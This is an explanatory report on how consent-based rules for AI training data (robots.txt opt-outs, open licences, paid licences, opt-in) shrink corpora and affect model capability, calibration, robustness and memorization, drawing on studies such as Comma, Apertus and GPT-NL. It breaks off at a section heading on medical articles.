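# Training AI Only on Consented or Licensed Data: Effects on Calibration, Robustness, Refusal and Privacy

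## What consent rules remove from training data, and what could be lost

A developer can train a language model only on text whose owners allow that use. Some developers exclude websites that disallow AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically. Others use only openly licensed text, or pay publishers for access. Each rule produces a restricted corpus, a training collection limited to permitted text. These rules are meant to respect the owners, but they could make models less safe. A model trained on less text, or on a different mix, may state its confidence less reliably, cope worse with unusual inputs, handle harmful requests badly, or reproduce more private details of the people whose text remains in the corpus.

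Developers build a language model in stages. During pretraining, a neural network processes hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens of text, which are words or fragments of words, and adjusts its internal settings to get better at predicting the next token. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage, but it is trained to follow instructions, be helpful and refuse harmful requests only in post-training, which uses much smaller sets of examples. Consent rules matter mainly for pretraining, because that is the stage that uses the web text.

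Most of that text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has collected web pages since 2008. Well-known corpora such as C4, RefinedWeb, Dolma and FineWeb are cleaned-up extracts from it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, describes a starting pool of 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. The archive's crawler obeys whatever refusal a website has in place on the day it visits. If the owner first objects in 2023, pages collected in 2015 are still in the archive, and a developer who wants to honour the objection has to remove them. *Apertus* (2025), which documents an open Swiss model, reports doing this for every crawl since 2013.

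### Four rules and three hard cases

People use "consented data" to mean at least four different things. One is opt-out compliance, which means leaving out sites that have told AI crawlers to stay away, usually through robots.txt, a small text file that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. Owners who list nothing there are treated as consenting. The file gives owners only crude control, because it identifies crawlers by name and owners have to keep up with the names. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement, describes robots.txt as a preference signal used as a licensing system. Among existing alternatives, *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news-industry standards body IPTC, recommends thirteen techniques to publishers, but hardly anyone outside the news industry uses the more exotic ones.

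Under an open-licensing rule, text without a licence is excluded by default rather than included, because copyright attaches to an original work as soon as someone writes it down. Developers may use only openly licensed data, which anyone may use, change and share, and public-domain text, which has no copyright.

A paid license is a contract between one owner and one developer, so the permitted corpus differs from company to company. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that the Wall Street Journal, Le Monde, Bild and several other newspapers with licensing deals admit OpenAI's crawlers while refusing everyone else's.

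Under individual opt-in, text can be used only if the person who made it, or on a stricter reading the person it describes, agrees first. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) favour opt-in for training data in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, partly because many owners are barely aware of scraping and so can hardly object to it.

So the rules differ over what silence means and over whose word counts as the owner's. Three awkward documents bring this out.

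| Rule | News article copied onto another site | Public court record naming a private person | Forum post licensed by the platform, not its writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out compliance | Stays if the copying site admits crawlers | Stays unless the host site objects | Depends on the platform's robots.txt |
| Open licensing | Goes, unless the newspaper itself licensed it openly | Stays where the record is in the public domain | Goes, unless the writer accepted an open licence on posting |
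| Paid licensing | Stays only for a developer with a deal covering the article | Stays where nobody holds a right to sell | Stays, whether or not the writer sees any money |
| Individual opt-in | Goes until the journalist or newspaper agrees | Goes, if the person named must agree | Goes until the writer agrees |

Copied articles can stay in training data after the original site is filtered out. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, filtered FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web text, by robots.txt and then searched both versions for runs of fifty units of text that also appear on nytimes.com. The share of documents with a match fell from 0.354% to 0.267%, about three-quarters of the original rate. When they checked the remaining matches by hand, they found that many were Times material republished at other addresses, which a filter on web addresses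 cannot catch.

The person with the most at stake in the court record may be a debtor or witness named in the judgment, who has no copyright in it, so three of the four rules don't require that person's consent. A corpus can therefore have permission from every copyright holder and still include information about many people who never agreed to be in it.

Forum posts are the most common of the three cases. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) estimates that sites made up mainly of users' contributions supply between 28% and 40% of the tokens in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, with wide margins of error. On these sites, the platform writes the robots.txt file and signs the contracts.

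Refusals often come from someone other than the website's owner. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million websites in five European countries in October 2026 and traced each opt-out to the party that had set it. Defaults chosen by web platforms and hosting companies accounted for 15% of opt-outs in some countries and 78% in the Czech Republic, where one shop-building platform had switched the refusal on for its customers. On platforms that turned the setting on by default, 60% to 95% of sites carried the refusal, compared with at most 2.1% where owners had to turn it on themselves. The absence of a refusal may not reflect the owner's choice either, since a platform that sets none leaves its customers' sites open without asking them.

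### How much text each rule removes

Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 web domains behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, using archived copies of each site to reconstruct its robots.txt file and terms of service month by month from 2016 to April 2024. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens came from sites that fully blocked at least one major AI or archive crawler. By April 2024 the figure was 5% to 7%, and among the largest domains it was 20% to 33%. Terms of service were more restrictive, with 45% of C4 coming from sites whose terms limited crawling or AI use. The margins on the terms figures are very wide (for RefinedWeb, 53% plus or minus 30 points), and the researchers noted that most crawlers ignore such terms. A developer who honours the terms would therefore lose roughly half the corpus, compared with a small share for one who honours only robots.txt.

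Those numbers are now out of date. Fan and colleagues applied the robots.txt files of January 2025 to FineWeb-Edu, which removed 8% of its tokens. Later that year, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that websites had blocked Common Crawl from crawling by August 2025. They sampled only from the million most-visited sites, and popular sites block crawlers more often, so 20% is probably too high for the corpus as a whole. The 8% is probably too low by now, because blocking kept rising through 2025.

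Lawenda's count is the newest and much lower than these, with between 0.70% of reachable sites opting out in Germany and 3.82% in the Czech Republic. But it counts every site equally, so a bakery's home page matters as much as a national newspaper. Among the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31% opted out. The count also misses refusals, because Lawenda's lists came from Common Crawl and sites that block Common Crawl seldom get onto them. In Slovakia, where the domain registry publishes its full list, 4.30% of a random sample opted out, against 2.94% of sites on the Common Crawl list. Blocking inside a delivery network such as Cloudflare, which stands between many websites and their visitors, leaves no trace in robots.txt. Site owners have more reason to want such blocking than they used to. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) put AI training at 52% of crawler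 requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025.

How much data a consent rule removes also depends on which signals the developer checks. Lee and colleagues searched samples from CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, for any sign of ownership. They found copyright notices in the captions, images or metadata of about 2.6% of the English-language samples they could download, which scales to roughly 122 million samples in the full set. Watermarks were more common, appearing on 106 of 955 randomly chosen images, which puts the true share between 9% and 13%. None of the automatic detectors the researchers tried could find them reliably. Of the samples from the fifty largest domains, 60% came from sites whose terms forbid scraping. The different kinds of copyright notice rarely appeared on the same sample, so a curator who checks for only one kind misses most of the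 samples marked with the others.

All of these audits count refusals, so they don't measure what the other three rules would remove. Open licensing excludes text whose owners have said nothing as well as text whose owners have refused. Nearly all of the web is in the first group, so the loss must be many times larger than 8%. Under paid licensing, the loss depends on the developer's budget. For opt-in, the best hint is Lawenda's 2.1%. If inertia keeps owners from giving permission as much as it keeps them from refusing, an opt-in rule for the whole web would leave a developer with very little text.

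### The law in late 2026

Under Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, as Lawenda summarizes it, anyone may copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightholder has opted out in an appropriate manner, such as a machine-readable signal. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect these opt-outs. The EU's Court of Justice is considering whether the exception covers training language models. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, treats training as copying, and the court's press release, *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), reports his view that the exception generally permits it. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule, and he considered the training questions hypothetical in this case. Germany's highest civil court is due to decide a photographer's suit over a training dataset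 on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). American courts instead apply fair use, a case-by-case defence for unlicensed copying. In June 2025, a federal judge held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but its library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. An appeals court has since ruled against Ross, a legal research company that trained its system on another firm's editorial work, though Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court insisted this was not a generative AI case. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, still called US law on AI training unsettled on 5 November 2026. These copyright rules protect people who make works, but do not extend to people who are merely described in them.

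### The argument that consent costs safety

Consent rules could affect four properties of a model. Calibration is how closely the probability a model gives its answers matches how often those answers are right. Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance on inputs that are rare, unlike the training data or deliberately misleading. Refusal behaviour is declining harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Memorization is storing information about particular training examples that the model could not infer from general patterns.

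The case that a consent rule damages one of these needs three premises:

1. The rule changes the size of the corpus, its content, or how often training repeats it.
2. The property depends on the thing that changed.
3. Later training does not repair the loss.

All three have to hold for the same property and the same change, which is a demanding requirement. For example, when a web corpus holds more text than a training run uses, as it often does, removing some of it doesn't reduce the amount the model trains on. To measure what they call the data compliance gap, Fan and colleagues trained one model on the filtered corpus and another on the unfiltered one, using 100 billion tokens for each. The filtered corpus was 8% smaller but still had text to spare, so both models trained on the same amount of text, drawn from different corpora.

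If a rule removes text and a developer has no spare text to replace it, keeping the same training budget means repeating some of what remains. With *D* tokens of distinct text and a budget of *T* training tokens, the developer makes *T*/*D* passes, or epochs, through the corpus. Removing a fraction *r* of the text raises the number of epochs by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*), so removing 8% turns one epoch into about 1.09, and removing half turns it into two. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining data, cut 8.4% of the pretraining documents with its stronger filter and trained the filtered models for slightly more than one epoch, so that they processed as many tokens as the unfiltered baseline. A developer could instead accept a shorter run and train on fewer tokens. Either choice can be reasonable, but researchers comparing models have to state which one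 they made.

Of the ways consent rules change training data, the loss of content is the hardest to reason about, because owners do not refuse at random. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55% of news outlets with a high rating for factual reporting blocked OpenAI's training crawler, against 4% of those with a low rating. Rare facts seem especially likely to be lost. When Google researchers built *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of obscure factual knowledge, they dropped every question whose reference page belonged to a publisher using AI opt-out controls. This cut the set by 30%, from 2,664 questions to 1,855. That share is several times the share of text that opt-outs remove from a general corpus, though some of the answers must also exist on pages without a block.

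Other measurements are less worrying. Fan and colleagues sorted documents by topic and format and found that filtering changed the mix little, apart from somewhat less news and science and somewhat more personal blogging. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no decline in the educational quality of FineWeb. The share of tokens above the quality threshold rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. They did find that the share of text from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% in a 2020 release to 0.26% in a 2025 one, but the web changed a great deal in those years, and blocking is only one possible cause.

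The third premise probably applies differently to calibration, robustness, refusal and privacy. Developers teach refusal largely in post-training, so they can still fill a gap in the base model at that stage. Post-training is less likely to supply a fact that is missing from the corpus, although a chatbot can still look it up on a live page. Fewer sites block these lookups than block training. Of the top million sites, 10.6% block OpenAI's training crawler and 6.5% block the one that fetches pages to answer a user's question.

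### One corpus, cut in half three ways

Four hypothetical developers start with the same corpus of a trillion tokens. The first discards half at random. The second keeps only the half whose owners permit training. The third scores every document for toxicity and discards the more toxic half. The fourth keeps the whole corpus. All four train the same kind of model with the same computing budget and the same post-training. Removing half the corpus is a much larger cut than robots.txt makes today, but it is close to what the terms of service would remove if developers obeyed them.

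The tempting comparison is the whole corpus against the permitted half, and it mixes two effects. Write *Q* for a model's score on some property. Then

*Q*(whole) − *Q*(permitted) = [*Q*(whole) − *Q*(random)] + [*Q*(random) − *Q*(permitted)]

The first bracket measures the loss from halving the text, whatever the reason for the cut, and the second measures the loss due to consent. In an invented example, the scores are 90 for the whole corpus, 84 for the random half and 82 for the permitted half. Six of the eight points lost come from halving the corpus, and a developer could recover them with more text of any permitted kind. The other two come from losing what the refusing owners had written, and more of the same permitted text would not recover them. The second bracket can also be negative, which means the permitted half is better than a random one. Repetition largely cancels out when the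 two halves are compared, since both have the same number of tokens and go through the same number of epochs.

Owners refuse permission for whole websites, whereas a random draw of documents leaves a few pages from nearly every site. If an obscure fact appears on three pages of one website, the random draw will probably keep at least one of them, but the owner's refusal removes all three. Drawing whole sites at random, matched for total tokens, separates the effect of losing entire sites from the effect of losing these particular sites. If the permitted half contains more republished text than the random half, it also holds less distinct material than its token count suggests, and part of the apparent effect of consent is due to repetition.

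The toxicity half is included because many experiments on removing pretraining data select text for its harmfulness, regardless of permission. Their results apply to consent rules only to the extent that both kinds of filtering remove similar text, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Hyperpartisan and unreliable news sites are among the least likely to block AI crawlers, so a permitted half could easily contain a larger share of troubling text than the full corpus. A finding about models trained on too little of such text might then suggest the opposite of what consent rules would do.

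## How models trained on permitted text compare with others

Fan and colleagues come closest to the controlled comparison described above, because they changed the training text and held everything else fixed. Their models have 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and use the design of Meta's Llama models. They counted a site as opted out if its robots.txt file disallowed at least one crawler on a list that included those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Common Crawl.

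Fan and colleagues measured the data compliance gap in two ways. The exact method is to train a model from scratch on each corpus, which requires a full run for each. The second method takes less compute. It starts from a model trained only on filtered text and finishes its training twice, once on more filtered text and once with some of the refused text mixed back in. They did this with a model that had processed 90 billion tokens, adding 10 billion more, and with one that had processed 1.6 trillion, adding 100 billion. The second method only approximates the gap, since a model may learn more from text used at the end of training than from the same text spread over the whole run.

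The from-scratch runs used 100 billion tokens and both corpora contained more than that, so removing a random 8% of the text would have made almost no difference. Any real gap between these models must come from the content of the text whose owners refused permission.

### General knowledge after an 8% cut

On ten standard benchmarks of common sense, school science and general knowledge, the unfiltered model averaged 42.5 and the filtered model 42.8. The filtered model's lead comes entirely from Winogrande, a test with two options per question, where it scored 57.5 against 52.2. Without Winogrande, the unfiltered model leads by 41.4 to 41.1. Fan and colleagues trained each model once, so their scores can't be used to estimate how much two runs on identical text would differ, but differences this small look like chance.

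The models were also too weak for some of these tests. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, both scored within a point of the 20% expected from guessing. Both scored 32.0 on MMLU, a broad four-option exam where guessing would give 25. If neither model knows the answers, we can't tell from their scores that one has read less of the relevant text. The equal averages are decent evidence that honouring opt-outs leaves basic language ability intact, but much weaker evidence about detailed knowledge, which larger models absorb more readily. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap grows with model size.

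To test what would happen if every news publisher opted out, they also used a list of 1,158 news sites to remove about another 4% of the tokens and trained a third model, which averaged 42.6. It did no worse on questions about recently changed facts or political claims, where they had expected news to matter most. They attribute this to the same facts appearing elsewhere, often in republished articles, which fits the copied Times material they had found in the filtered corpus. If they are right, filtering looks harmless partly because it leaves some of the publishers' content in the corpus.

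### Falsified claims, tables and medicine

Averages can hide losses in particular kinds of knowledge, so Fan and colleagues also used Pinocchio, a benchmark that sorts factual questions by type. The filtered model did noticeably worse on two types: facts from tables, lists or databases, and claims deliberately altered to mislead a language model.

The result on falsified claims is the most direct evidence that consent-based filtering weakens a form of robustness, but it is limited. The researchers published both gaps as a chart without numbers, and each gap comes from a single pair of models. The gap on Pinocchio was smaller in the model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens. The researchers suggest that structured facts are common on scientific and biomedical sites, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. Both kinds of site often refuse crawlers, so the explanation is plausible,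 though the researchers did not test it separately.

Restoring refused text late in training had the clearest effect in medicine. The restored pages came from nine medical sites, including WebMD, Healthline and JAMA Network. In the longer run, the score on PubMedQA, a set of questions drawn from biomedical research, rose from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on Pinocchio's health and science questions rose from 44.5 to 46.9. In the shorter run, the PubMedQA score fell slightly, from 57.4 to 57.0, and the Pinocchio score rose slightly, from 41.5 to 42.1. Restoring news sites, or maths and science sites, had no consistent effect on the corresponding tests.

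The amounts of restored text were very unequal. The medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens, the maths and science sites 1.4 billion and the news sites 1 billion. The researchers mixed each set into a filtered corpus of 4.5 trillion tokens in its natural proportion, so medical text made up roughly 0.2% of what the model then processed, and news about 0.02%. With so little news text, the lack of an effect is very weak evidence that news doesn't matter. The 2.4-point gain from medical text is surprising for such a small share, and the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

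### Less copying of the New York Times, and slightly less knowledge

Removing a publisher's text from the training data should make a model worse at reproducing it. Fan and colleagues tested this with 12,800 New York Times articles from the unfiltered corpus. They gave each model the first 256 tokens of an article and compared its continuation with the original. The average score for the longest unbroken match fell from 23.1 in the unfiltered model to 21.3 in the filtered one. BLEU, a measure of overlapping phrases, fell from 0.63 to 0.51.

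They then had another language model write two quizzes of 1,000 four-option questions from the same articles. In the first, the tested models had to pick the true continuation of a passage over versions with planted factual errors, and filtering lowered the score from 50.6 to 48.6. The second covered facts in the articles, and filtering lowered the score from 28.9 to 27.5. Both drops are in the expected direction, but the second is only 14 questions, which chance could easily produce, and guessing alone would score 25. The drop in copying is more reliable because it is based on thousands of articles. Even so, neither model copied much compared with Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from Alibaba, which scored 31.0 on the longest-match measure.

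Longer training on permitted text seems to recover the lost knowledge. A filtered model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens scored 30.2 on the facts quiz, higher than the unfiltered model trained on 100 billion, while its longest-match score stayed at 21.7. This suggests that many of the facts were still available in the permitted text. But the filtered model had seventeen times as much training, so the comparison doesn't show that filtering is harmless.

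### Building a corpus from open licences

The effect of an 8% cut is a poor guide to the effect of using only openly licensed text, which excludes nearly all of the web. To find out what remains, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected about eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text from 30 sources for *The Common Pile v0.1*. The largest sources are code and patents. Others include research papers, court decisions, parliamentary debates, Wikipedia, old books, Stack Exchange questions and answers, and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. They did not count text marked "non-commercial" or "no derivatives" as openly licensed.

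People often repost copyrighted work under an open licence they have no right to grant, a practice called licence laundering. Kandpal and colleagues therefore kept only sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had chosen the licence, which excluded some large collections, including OpenAlex and YouTube Commons. They also ignored licences attached to whole datasets, since the open licence on a corpus such as FineWeb doesn't cover the documents in it.

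For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons marks and checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand. A mark often applies only to a photograph on the page, so they kept a site only if all of its content carried an open licence. They acknowledge that some mistakes must remain, such as the inclusion of government documents that quote copyrighted books.

The cleaned and deduplicated text came to 1.8 terabytes. Openly licensed web pages came to 58 gigabytes, or roughly 15 billion tokens, and openly licensed news to less than half a gigabyte. Fan and colleagues, by comparison, had 4.5 trillion tokens of web text left after applying opt-outs. The two teams cleaned their text differently, so the comparison indicates only roughly how much more text an open-licensing rule removes.

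### Comma against Llama

Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on this text: Comma v0.1-1T on one trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on two trillion. They compared each with models of the same size, such as the first two generations of Llama, that were trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. To show how a model trained on far more data performs, they also included Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

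| Test | Comma 1T | Llama 1 | Comma 2T | Llama 2 | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad exam) | 42.4 | 34.8 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 77.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 52.8 | 44.5 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 57.2 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 62.6 | 76.2 | 64.4 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 70.8 | 77.2 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 78.2 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 36.5 | 19.9 | 44.2 | 26.1 | 94.5 |
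| Average of all eleven tests | 54.7 | 53.4 | 57.4 | 55.8 | 71.3 |
| Average without the two coding tests | 58.9 | 59.9 | 60.6 | 62.1 | 69.1 |

Kandpal and colleagues describe Comma as competitive with models of similar budget, and the overall averages support this. But Comma leads Llama only because of the two coding tests. Without them, Llama is ahead by one point in the first pair and by 1.5 points in the second. Comma's strength in coding is unsurprising, since about a third of its training tokens come from code, Stack Exchange and GitHub discussions.

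Comma and Llama also differ in ways other than permission. Comma's developers had two more years of published advice on cleaning data, mixing sources and ending a training run on the best text. If those methods helped, they could have hidden a loss caused by the licence rule. The comparison may instead exaggerate that loss, because Kandpal and colleagues built the mixture from a first version of the corpus and could presumably improve it. To check whether the result depended on their settings, they did two more one-trillion-token runs, one with a different batch size and one that also changed the order of the sources. These averaged 53.8 and 53.5, against 53.6 for the main run before its final averaging step.

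A smaller experiment in the same paper controls for much of this by training otherwise nearly identical models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The model trained on the Comma text had an average score of 40.8, compared with 36.2 to 37.6 for models trained on three earlier collections of permissively licensed text. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully cleaned web corpus not restricted by licence, scored 43.7.

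Almost all of the 2.9-point shortfall comes from everyday knowledge. The two models were level on school science and MMLU, but on HellaSwag the Comma model scored 39.9 and the FineWeb model 48.2. Kandpal and colleagues point to research linking HellaSwag scores to personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports, all of which their corpus mostly lacks. But when Fan and colleagues applied opt-out filtering, the share of blogs in the corpus rose slightly. The two consent rules can therefore change the content of a corpus in different ways, and a weakness found under one may not appear under the other.

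Some of the shortfall may also be due to cleaning rather than licensing. OSCAR, a relatively lightly filtered web corpus with no licence rule, scored 40.9, almost the same as Comma. It therefore trailed FineWeb, which is more carefully cleaned web text, by about as much as Comma did.

### What repeating the text costs

Kandpal and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens, more than the best openly licensed sources could supply, so they repeated those sources. To see which sources were most useful, they first trained a small model on each of the larger ones. They then used the useful sources, and the small ones they assumed to be good, up to six times during training. They used only a quarter of the patents, whose language is repetitive and unlike ordinary prose.

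In their published mixture, sources used six times supply about 74% of the training tokens. The mixture holds about 315 billion tokens when each document is counted once, so by the *T*/*D* formula the model made an average of 3.2 passes over the data.

Repeating text that much seems to do little harm. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that, with a fixed amount of distinct text, up to four passes lower a model's prediction error almost as well as new text would, and that the benefit of further passes eventually falls to zero. Comma's training had already made more than four passes over its most heavily used sources. But the alternative was to use more text from weaker sources, and Kandpal and colleagues cite evidence that repeating good text can work better.

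For Comma 2T, the team trained on the one-trillion-token mixture about twice, which meant 16 passes over some sources. The average score still rose by 2.7 points and MMLU by 7.4, although ARC-Challenge fell by 7. Since the longer run used no new text, repetition evidently still helped. The team had no second trillion tokens of new permitted text to train on, so it is unclear how much more that would have helped. They also changed the batch size and learning rate between the two runs, and they expect a mixture designed for two trillion tokens to do better.

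Repetition therefore matters more under the stricter rules than under opt-outs. A developer who allows only open licences has to train on the same text several times to reach a trillion tokens, and leading developers now train on tens of trillions. To reach 36 trillion, a developer would have to go through Comma's distinct text more than a hundred times.

### Apertus: opt-outs at full scale

The Apertus models from Switzerland were trained under the milder rule at a much larger scale. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe the first generation, which has models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages. They checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English and million non-English websites that contributed the most text. Applying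 those opt-outs to all the earlier crawls removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens.

The developers kept sites whose file they could not retrieve and any site outside the two lists. They allowed only permissively licensed code, replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and removed the most toxic 5% of web documents in nine languages. The training method also limits word-for-word memorization.

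The smaller Apertus model did well for its size. It averaged 65.8 on tests of general language understanding, against 65.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. It also scored higher on factual knowledge, 56.9 to 53.2, though that average includes several tests of regional knowledge, which suit a model trained on many languages. Llama was slightly ahead on MMLU alone. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus matched the corresponding Llama model on language understanding but scored much lower on MMLU, 65.2 to 75.9.

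A low learning rate, rather than the missing publishers, may explain that last gap. In *Apertus 1.5*, which documents the October 2026 update, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) found that doubling the large model's learning rate gave better results, and concluded that the original setting was probably too low. That would also help explain why the first 70-billion-parameter model improved so little on the small one.

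Apertus 1.5 trains both models further, the smaller on 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on 2 trillion, and adds images and audio. The same opt-out rule applies to new material if its record includes the address of the page it came from. Some image collections record only where the image file is stored, which may be a hosting service with no authority over the picture. The developers note that they could not apply site-level opt-outs to those collections.

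Xu and colleagues also report that the amount of data lost depends heavily on how a filter treats sites with no recorded preference. For MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with images, excluding sites known to refuse permission removed about 2% of the data. Keeping only sites already in their database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96%.

The update also shows that permitted-text models trail other recent models in late 2026. Before post-training, Apertus 1.5 8B averages 43.5 on factual knowledge, compared with 42.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, and 60.1 for Qwen3.5 9B. On reasoning, mathematics and code, it scores 53.1 to Qwen's 71.9. The large Apertus model scores 47.3 on factual knowledge, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 scores 58.0 and Qwen3.5 27B, with less than half as many parameters as Apertus, scores 67.7. Comma is further behind. It trailed Qwen3 8B by 14 points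 in 2025, and Alibaba has since released several newer versions of Qwen.

An 8% cut is unlikely to have caused gaps this large. Other models with published training data score much closer to Apertus. Among the smaller models, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 averages 42.6 on factual knowledge and Marin 8B averages 42.9. Among the larger models, Olmo 3 32B leads Apertus by about four points and several others are within three. The models far ahead come from companies that release their models but not all of the training data. Their advantage could come from larger budgets, better methods or text that nobody else has, and benchmark scores can't separate these causes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail the rest, and that developers offer the most capable models only through proprietary services.

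### GPT-NL: buying what licences leave out

The Dutch model GPT-NL uses both openly licensed text and text covered by paid agreements. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes the open part, which has 36 billion tokens of Dutch, 207 billion of English, 48 billion of other languages (mainly German) and 232 billion of code. Its licence rule is stricter than Comma's because it excludes text under "share-alike" licences, including Wikipedia. These licences require anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms. The researchers excluded such text because a court might decide that a language model is an adaptation of its training text.

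The remaining text is largely official. Municipal council documents supply 14.1 billion of the Dutch tokens, and court rulings, government announcements and old archives supply much of the rest. The web contributes almost nothing. The researchers extracted 2.8 billion Dutch tokens from pages with some Creative Commons mark in seven Common Crawl snapshots, but only about 0.04 billion were left after they removed unsuitable licences and checked the largest sites by hand.

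To fill the gap, the project signed agreements with the national consortium of Dutch news publishers and other partners for about 25 billion more Dutch tokens. Paid or specially licensed text makes up around 40% of the Dutch tokens in the full corpus. The licensed news is meant to supply recent information about the world, since the public collections contain little of it. Outsiders can't rebuild the full corpus because the project publishes only a description of the licensed part.

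GPT-NL's developers designed it mainly to interpret information from databases and documents supplied when a user asks a question, so they are less concerned about gaps in its stored knowledge. Their paper describes the corpus but gives no benchmark scores, so it doesn't show how much the purchased news improved the model.

Public-domain text can also support much narrower models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), released in October, presents a 3.1-billion-word corpus of Polish from before 1918 and models trained from scratch on it. The libraries that hold the documents it takes from the Internet Archive list 93% of them as public domain. Its models are limited to an earlier period by design, but any developer who relies on expired copyright gets some of the same bias towards old text.

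### Text written by other models

These projects also treat machine-written training text differently, which further complicates the comparison. Kandpal and colleagues exclude text generated by models trained on unlicensed data. Van Oort and colleagues allow a language model to translate or rephrase permitted material, but not to add new facts. For example, they turned entries in Wikidata, an open database, into simple Dutch sentences and had Microsoft's Phi-4 rewrite them more naturally.

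Roughly a third of the example conversations used to post-train Apertus 1.5 include step-by-step reasoning written by a larger model. If the larger model learned from text whose owners refuse AI training, some of what it learned can reach Apertus indirectly. The benchmark scores of Apertus 1.5 after post-training therefore don't cleanly measure what a model can learn from permitted text alone.

### Who tested for safety

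Most results so far concern capability. The projects differ a good deal in what else they measured and in whether they trained a matching model on data not limited by consent.

| Project | Matching model without the consent rule | Safety-related tests of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Yes, at 1.5 billion parameters | Falsified claims and copying of news articles; no tests of refusal or calibration |
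| Comma | No, though small models compare whole corpora | None |
| Apertus 1.0 | No | Safety benchmarks, manual checks for harmful answers, and memorization |
| Apertus 1.5 | No | Safety benchmarks, refusal of harmless requests, invented facts, and manual checks in areas such as weapons and cyberattacks |
| GPT-NL | No | None in the corpus paper, which reviews the risks of each dataset instead |

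A model still needs testing even if its training corpus has been cleaned. Kandpal and colleagues filtered many of Comma's sources for toxic language and removed email addresses and phone numbers from most of them, but they tested the finished models only on knowledge, reasoning and code. Van Oort and colleagues knowingly kept archives with a lot of harmful content because the material is valuable for Dutch history. They generally plan to repeat high-risk datasets less often during training, but the effect of the archives on a model's behavior has to be tested separately.

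The Apertus developers tested behaviour, but their scores combine the effects of the opt-out rule, the toxicity filter and post-training. Fan and colleagues could isolate the effect of permission, but they worked with small base models that had not been trained to refuse requests. None of these projects measured refusal or calibration in two models that differed only in whether the owners had permitted use of the training text.

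## Whether less data makes a model's confidence less reliable

A model trained on less text will usually make more mistakes. Its calibration gets worse only if its confidence doesn't fall along with its accuracy, so researchers need to measure accuracy and calibration separately.

### Measuring confidence

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by the probability the model gave them, such as 60% to 70%. In each bin they compare the average probability with the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

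ECE = Σ (*nₘ*/*N*) × |accuracy in bin *m* − average confidence in bin *m*|

Here *N* is the number of answers and *nₘ* is the number in bin *m*. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero. Two other measures combine calibration with accuracy, and lower is better for both:

Log loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*fᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

In the log loss, *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer to question *i*, so a confident mistake costs a lot. In the Brier score, *fᵢ* is the probability it gave to its own answer, and *oᵢ* is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. (For questions with more than two options, some researchers add up the squared errors over all of them.)

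Suppose three models each answer the same ten yes-or-no questions, and each states the same confidence every time.

| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 9 of 10 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| B | 70% | 7 of 10 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| C | 90% | 7 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.25 |

If losing data turns model A into model B, accuracy falls by 20 points and the Brier score more than doubles, but ECE stays at zero because confidence falls along with accuracy. If it turns A into C, accuracy falls by the same amount but confidence doesn't, so users get no extra warning that the answers are worse.

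### A licence filter on medical articles

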